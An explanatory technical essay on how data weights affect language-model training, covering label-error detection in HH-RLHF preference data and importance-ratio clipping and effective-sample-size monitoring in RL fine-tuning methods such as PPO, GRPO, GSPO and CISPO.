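A weight can reduce the influence of a wrong label but can't correct it. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) looked for wrong labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Without a trusted set, they compared each of the 160,800 training pairs with the 15 pairs whose prompts were most similar.

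They showed a language model each of a preference pair's neighbours in turn and measured how much it changed the probability of the pair's recorded preference. They flagged the 8,500 pairs with the most unusual average changes and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare each with its most contradictory neighbour. Gemini judged the flagged pair to be at fault in 32% of cases, compared with 15% for randomly chosen pairs. In one faulty pair from the test data, a user who had been drinking asked about driving. The recorded preference favoured an answer that suggested trying to drive first over one that offered to call an Uber.

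Song and colleagues then trained a 9-billion-parameter model with DPO on four versions of the data. The table shows how often each resulting model favoured the answer labelled as better. The last column covers 142 test pairs whose labels Gemini had reversed.

| Training data | Original test labels | Test labels after repair | Reversed test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs kept | 68.5% | 69.2% | 69.0% |
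| Confirmed errors deleted | 68.8% | 69.6% | 71.8% |
| All flagged pairs deleted, without asking Gemini | 68.8% | 69.7% | 72.5% |
| Wrong preferences reversed, other faulty pairs deleted | 69.0% | 69.8% | 70.4% |

Cleaning helped slightly, but these results cannot show that repair is better than deletion. The two differ by only about 17 of 8,486 pairs on the repaired test. Each version of the data had one full training run, and the deletion run used older software. When the researchers continued training from a shared checkpoint with five random seeds, every repaired run beat every uncleaned run on the reversed pairs.

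The gains were probably small because the correct pairs already had more influence on the model than the faulty ones. After one pass through the data, the model matched only 41% of the labels on confirmed errors, compared with 71% on clean pairs.

Repair has a possible advantage because it replaces a bad lesson with a good one, while deletion only removes the bad one. It also carries more risk, since reversing a correct label creates a new error. Suppose that a wrong label does $c$ times as much harm as a right one does good, and that a label is wrong with probability $q$. On this simple account, the developer should

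- keep the pair if $q<\frac{1}{1+c}$,
- reverse it if $q>\frac{c}{1+c}$,
- and delete it in between.

If $c$ is 2, the limits are one-third and two-thirds. Gemini's verdicts may not always reach the two-thirds limit. Of the 191 errors it confirmed in the test data, at least one of two other AI judges agreed on 118, or 62%, and both agreed on 38. Reversing the label does not help if both answers in a pair are bad, so the researchers deleted 974 such pairs from the repaired version. They left partial weights to future work, so they did not test downweighting directly.

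Deletion can also remove rare topics. A prompt on an unusual subject has no close neighbours, so the model's reaction to them may reflect the change of subject and not a wrong label. Song and colleagues measured this isolation with the score

$$1-\frac{\text{number of pairs that have this one among their 15 nearest}}{15}.$$

They never deleted a pair that scored above 0.9, a score which means that at most one other pair had it as a neighbour. This rule protected the most isolated 1.5% of prompts, but it also kept 39 confirmed errors. It serves the same purpose as the coverage requirement in surveys. Because all the cleaned versions used the rule, the results don't show how much it helped.

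### When the trusted set is small, narrow or wrong

Adding a few thousand trusted examples can improve a model as much as adding tens of thousands of training examples. Increasing DORM's trusted set from 3,500 to 10,000 examples raised its RewardBench score from 90.2% to 91.5%, as much as doubling the training data from 50,000 to 100,000 did.

The size of the trusted set needed also depends on the task. Driss and colleagues needed only 250 trusted pairs to adapt general preferences to science questions. But when they used 3,000 Arena pairs with expert-level prompts to weight all 155,577 general pairs, the loss on new expert pairs first fell and then rose, while the loss on the trusted pairs kept falling. The expert pairs came from the same source as the training data, so there was probably less to gain from reweighting, and the weights probably began to fit quirks of the sample sooner. They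 used another 100 examples to decide when to stop.

If nothing holds a learned weight near its starting value, it can fall to zero simply because its example doesn't help with the trusted set. For instance, if a developer's trusted examples cover honesty but not privacy, good training examples about privacy may lose their weight. Adding more trusted examples about honesty won't solve this. DORM's penalty limits such changes, and including trusted examples from every important subject would help the algorithm retain good training examples.

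Wrong labels in the trusted set are harder to notice, because the algorithm treats them as the goal. DORM and the in-context approximation were both tested with corrupted training data but a clean trusted set, so those tests don't show how much such errors matter. Real trusted data may contain many. HelpSteer2, which supplied a fifth of DORM's trusted set and received the highest weight, gives the top rating to an answer with unverifiable citations. In HH-RLHF's test data, Gemini flagged 18% of randomly chosen pairs. Random mistakes partly cancel out in a large trusted set, but if raters consistently prefer fluent answers with invented sources, the algorithm will give more weight to training examples that teach the same habit.

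## Probability ratios in reinforcement learning from feedback

In reinforcement learning, an assistant learns from scores that a reward model gives its answers. In mathematics and programming, software that checks the answers can supply the scores instead. Extreme weights arise without anyone choosing them, because the assistant changes while it is learning from answers it wrote earlier.

Writing answers takes a lot of time, so developers often generate a large batch and use it for several updates. Some let generation and training run side by side, which is called asynchronous training. Either way, an older version of the model wrote many of the answers. The importance weight of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ corrects for this:

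$$w(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t,\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the current model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the probability under the old one, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before token $t$. The weight is a product because a model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for the answer's $T$ tokens.

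### A product over a thousand tokens

If the current model gives each token of a 1,000-token answer a probability 1% higher than the old model did, the weight is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. If each probability is 1% lower, the weight is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. In a batch that contains both answers, the second answer has practically no influence. The geometric means of the token ratios are only 1.01 and 0.99.

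In practice, some token ratios are above 1 and others are below 1, so they partly cancel when multiplied. Suppose the logarithms of the ratios are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The effective sample size is then 99% of the batch if a developer weights each token separately. If the developer weights whole answers, the effective sample size is 37% of the batch for answers of 100 tokens and less than 0.01% for answers of 1,000 tokens.

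Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that the number of answers needed for an accurate estimate is roughly $e^L$, where $L$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. Here, $L$ is the average log weight over answers written by the current model. If the two models differ by a similar amount at every token, $L$ grows in proportion to the length of the answer, so the required number of answers grows exponentially with length.

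One of their examples uses coin tosses, which can stand in for tokens. Suppose the data comes from 1,000 tosses of a fair coin and the target is a coin that lands heads 55% of the time. Then $L$ is about 5, and the theorem gives a requirement of about 150 repetitions of the whole series. This is only a rough guide, because the logarithm of the weight typically varies by about 3, which changes the weight by a factor of about 20. A calculation based on the variance gives 21,000 repetitions. Doubling the number of tosses squares both estimates.

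The variance is larger because a few rare, enormous weights dominate it. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that averaging the logarithms of the weights reduces this effect, and that $L$ can be finite even when the variance is infinite. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that Kish's effective sample size, which depends on the variance, is at most $n/e^L$, so 1,000 answers with $L=5$ have an effective sample size of no more than about 7.

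Chatterjee and Diaconis also warn against judging accuracy by the variance measured in the sample. Suppose one answer in 10,000 has a weight of 5,000 and the rest have a weight of 0.5. A batch of 64 will almost certainly contain only answers with a weight of 0.5, so its measured effective sample size will be 64, the maximum. But the average weight in that batch will be 0.5, when it should be 1. The documentation page *training inference mismatch*, for the training library Swift, lists both the average weight and the effective sample size among the figures developers can log.

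### A cap that rises with the sample

Ionides (2008), in *Truncated Importance Sampling*, studied what happens when a statistician replaces each weight with

$$w'=\min(w,\tau).$$

This is the same operation as trimming in surveys. As the sample size $n$ grows, the bias disappears if the cap $\tau$ keeps rising, and the variance disappears if $\tau$ rises more slowly than $n$. Ionides recommends $\tau=\sqrt n$ as a good general choice. With 1,024 answers, that cap would reduce the weight of 21,000 to 32.

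Ionides tested capping by drawing data from a bell curve narrower than the target bell curve. Below a certain width, the uncapped estimate had infinite variance, while the capped one remained usable. A cap of $n^{1/4}$ was too strict, and its bias dominated in large samples. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari et al., 2024) instead adjusts the largest weights using a curve fitted to them. The usual methods for language models have fixed caps, so more data reduces their variance but not their bias.

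### Clipping tokens in PPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in 2017, uses the ratio of each token separately. For each token it maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where the advantage $A$ measures how much better the answer was than expected, and clip moves any ratio outside the range to its nearest end. The limit $\epsilon$ is often 0.2. The ratio $\rho_t$ acts as the weight on the token's gradient until clipping takes effect.

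A survey respondent whose weight is trimmed still counts at the cap, but a token clipped by PPO has no gradient and so does not count at all. Suppose the model's probability for a token has risen from 1% to 3%, a ratio of 3. If the answer was good, the token is clipped and has no effect until the next batch. If the answer was bad, clipping does not apply and the token has a weight of 3. On bad answers, clipping only stops the model from lowering a probability too far, so the weight has no upper limit.

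PPO needs a second model to estimate the expected reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) avoids this by generating several answers to each prompt. It calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of four answers earns 1 and the others earn 0, the advantages are 1.5 and −0.5. GRPO keeps PPO's token ratios and clipping.

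Token ratios introduce a bias even without clipping. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a token ratio corrects the probability of the next token but not the probability of the text before it. For example, if the current model begins more answers with "Sorry" than the old one did, everything after "Sorry" should also get more weight, but the token ratio raises the weight of only that first word.

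The right clipping range can also vary. Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on mathematics problems. The final average reward was 0.20 with $\epsilon=0.2$, 0.47 with 0.4 and 0.51 with 0.6. For a smaller model, the range made little difference.

### One ratio for the whole answer in GSPO

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, reported that GRPO could make large models collapse, often irreversibly, even if the developers went back to an earlier checkpoint. They blamed noise from the token ratios and proposed Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which gives every token in an answer the same ratio:

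$$s(y)=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/T}.$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so the two answers with weights of 21,000 and 0.00004 now have weights of 1.01 and 0.99. GSPO applies PPO's clipping rule to whole answers, with a range of only 0.9997 to 1.0004 in these experiments. That range corresponds to a true weight between 0.74 and 1.49 for an answer of 1,000 tokens, and between 0.05 and 55 for one of 10,000 tokens, so the same setting allows much larger changes in long answers.

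The bias is large in principle, because 1.01 is far from 21,000. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) compares the methods by bias and noise. The full product is unbiased but very noisy, while token ratios and GSPO's ratio are less noisy but biased.

Zheng and colleagues tested GSPO on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some parts of its network, called experts, for each token. After a single update, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same answer had changed, which made the token ratios jump. GRPO needed a workaround that reused the old choice of experts. GSPO trained stably without it and performed better for the same amount of computation, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO. In GSPO, one token with a ratio of 3 can clip a good 1,000-token answer if the other tokens have not changed.

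GSPO's success may come mainly from clipping, which leaves out answers whose probability has already changed enough, rather than from the importance weights. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared versions of GSPO with and without the weights, keeping the clipping in both, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. This result is plausible because the weights are so close to 1 that they change little.

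### Keeping rare tokens in CISPO

The AI company MiniMax reported a different problem with clipping. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), words such as "However", "Wait" and "Aha" often mark the point where a model reconsiders its reasoning. These words were rare in the base model's answers, so one update could raise their ratios a lot. Clipping then removed them from later updates on the same batch, which mattered because MiniMax made 16 rounds of updates per batch.

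Its remedy, Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization (CISPO), caps the weight and keeps the token. The contribution of each token to the objective is

$$\text{sg}\big(\min(\rho_t,1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\big)\,A\,\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where sg means that training treats the weight as a constant. This is much closer to survey trimming. The cap makes the gradient slightly biased, as the company acknowledged, because tokens with large ratios count for less than they should.

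In a competition mathematics test with a 32-billion-parameter model, CISPO needed half as many training steps to match DAPO, a version of GRPO with a higher upper limit. MiniMax still used CISPO in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites an outside comparison in which CISPO had the best long-run performance among algorithms from the previous year.

The case against clipping is unsettled, since GSPO discards far more tokens than GRPO, yet its paper reported better results. The damage may depend on how often the developer reuses each batch. Clipping could affect values as well as reasoning. If a model rarely begins an answer with a refusal, the first words of a rewarded refusal are the kind of tokens that clipping soon removes. MiniMax's comparison used only mathematics, so it did not test this.

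### Two programs running the same model

Ratios can differ from 1 even when the answers are new. Developers usually generate answers with one program, built for speed, and train with another. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the two can give very different probabilities with identical parameters. For some tokens, the generation program gave a probability of 1 and the training program gave 0.

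The full ratio for a token therefore has two parts:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta^{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{gen}}}=\frac{\pi_\theta^{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{gen}}}.$$

PPO's clipping limits the first part, which measures how far the model has moved. Yao and colleagues cap the second part, $k_t$, at a constant $C$ and multiply the gradient by the result, $\min(k_t,C)$. This method, called truncated importance sampling, gives too little weight to tokens that the generation program produced much too rarely, and it cannot restore tokens that the program never produced. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that the method kept training stable even when the generation program used very low-precision numbers. Several training libraries soon adopted it.

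The table shows the weight on the gradient of a token with a ratio of 3 in an answer of 1,000 tokens, where every other token has a ratio of 1. The caps of 2 are for illustration. In the last row, the ratio of 3 is between the two programs' probabilities.

| Method | Weight | In a good answer | In a bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token ratio without a cap | $\rho_t$ | 3 | 3 |
| PPO and GRPO, $\epsilon=0.2$ | $\rho_t$, or 0 if clipped | 0 | 3 |
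| GSPO | $s$, or 0 if clipped | 0 (whole answer) | 1.001 |
| CISPO | $\min(\rho_t,2)$ | 2 | 2 |
| Truncated correction | $\min(k_t,2)$ | 2 | 2 |

A cap on token weights that works for software differences can fail when the answers come from an older version of the model. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, tested both cases on arithmetic puzzles with a model of 0.6 billion parameters. Training on fresh answers from matching software reached 46.5% accuracy. With low-precision generation, accuracy was 26.4% without correction and 43.2% with token weights capped at 2. When the answers came from a model that was never updated during the run, the same cap gave 20.9%. The software error stays about the same size throughout training, while the gap between the old and current models keeps growing. Each biased update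 also moves the current model further from the old one, which makes the next correction harder.

### Monitoring the effective sample size

In 2026, several teams began to use the effective sample size to control training. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, using answers generated up to ten updates earlier. They weighted each answer by the product of all its token ratios. The effective sample size collapsed first, and then the reward and accuracy fell sharply. Capping the weights at 8 delayed the collapse longer than the other caps and masks they tried, but did not prevent it.

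Their method, VCPO, keeps that cap and also scales the learning rate by the square root of the effective sample size, measured relative to the effective sample size in ordinary training. If the effective sample size falls from 90% of the batch to 10%, the learning rate falls to a third. They calculate the effective sample size from the uncapped weights, since capping would hide the extreme ones. VCPO also subtracts a baseline from the rewards, chosen to minimise the variance.

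| Test | Accuracy, fresh answers | Accuracy, old answers with VCPO | GPU hours, fresh | GPU hours, VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic) | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143.2 | 89.6 |
| MATH-500 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134.4 | 92.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420.2 | 168.9 |

The 2.5-fold saving on AIME is partly due to a shorter run (220 steps instead of 300). On the other two tests, the number of steps was equal and VCPO saved about a third of the computation.

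*Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) adjusts the weights instead of the learning rate. It raises each weight to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and picks the largest $\alpha$ that gives the desired effective sample size. With $\alpha=0.1$, weights of 21,000 and 0.00004 become 2.7 and 0.37. GSPO computes its ratio the same way but fixes $\alpha$ at one divided by the answer's length, so it flattens the weights even when they are already nearly equal.

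Fakoor and colleagues adapted an older method, P3O, which replaces the clipping range with the weight $\min(\rho_t,e)$, where $e$ is the effective sample size of the token ratios as a share of the batch. A low $e$ caps the weights more tightly and strengthens a penalty for moving away from the model that wrote the answers, but no token drops out completely. With low-precision generation on an 8-billion-parameter model, GRPO's reward peaked at 0.54 and fell below 0.1 within about ten steps, while P3O's stayed above 0.49. But each version was run only once, and both methods collapsed in another test that sampled words less randomly. The effective sample size did not reflect that change in sampling because the recorded probabilities did not account for it.

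Li, Zhou and Lan propose sending the current parameters to the generation program whenever the effective sample size falls below half the batch. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, truncated importance sampling began to go wrong at step 11, exactly when the effective sample size fell below that threshold. Updating the generation program this way prevented collapses that clipping alone did not. The threshold was set for token ratios and would not suit ratios for whole answers, whose effective sample size is usually far smaller. In the smaller model, their method reached 31.7% with old answers, about the same as the best capped alternative but well below the 46.5% reached with fresh answers.

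### What the reward decides

If the ratios are exact and the old model could have written every relevant answer, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[w(y)\,A(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

On average, the weighted old answers give the same update as fresh answers with the same scores. The weight $w$ depends only on how likely each model is to write the answer, so the advantage $A$ determines whether training encourages honesty, flattery or anything else. If the reward model gives higher scores to the wrong answers, even perfect ratios cannot correct this.

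*ScienceIDE* (2026), which trained agents on scientific software, describes a failure that the ratios did not reveal. One run collapsed while the effective sample size of its ratios stayed between 95% and 98%. The developers audited one penalty, found that it applied to about 64% of completed attempts with a perfect score, and later switched it off. Correcting the importance weights would not have fixed that penalty. In another run, the share of groups in which every answer received the same reward rose from 10% to 47.5%. Those groups have zero advantage, so the model learns nothing from them, but they do not lower the effective sample size.

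As in surveys, the weights also depend on coverage. If the old model refuses a particular harmful request once in a million answers, a batch of 1,000 will almost never contain a refusal to reward. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) propose converting old tokens into ones that suit the current model, because token ratios compound over long answers. That could reduce the need for large weights, but the reward would still determine which answers the model learns to prefer.
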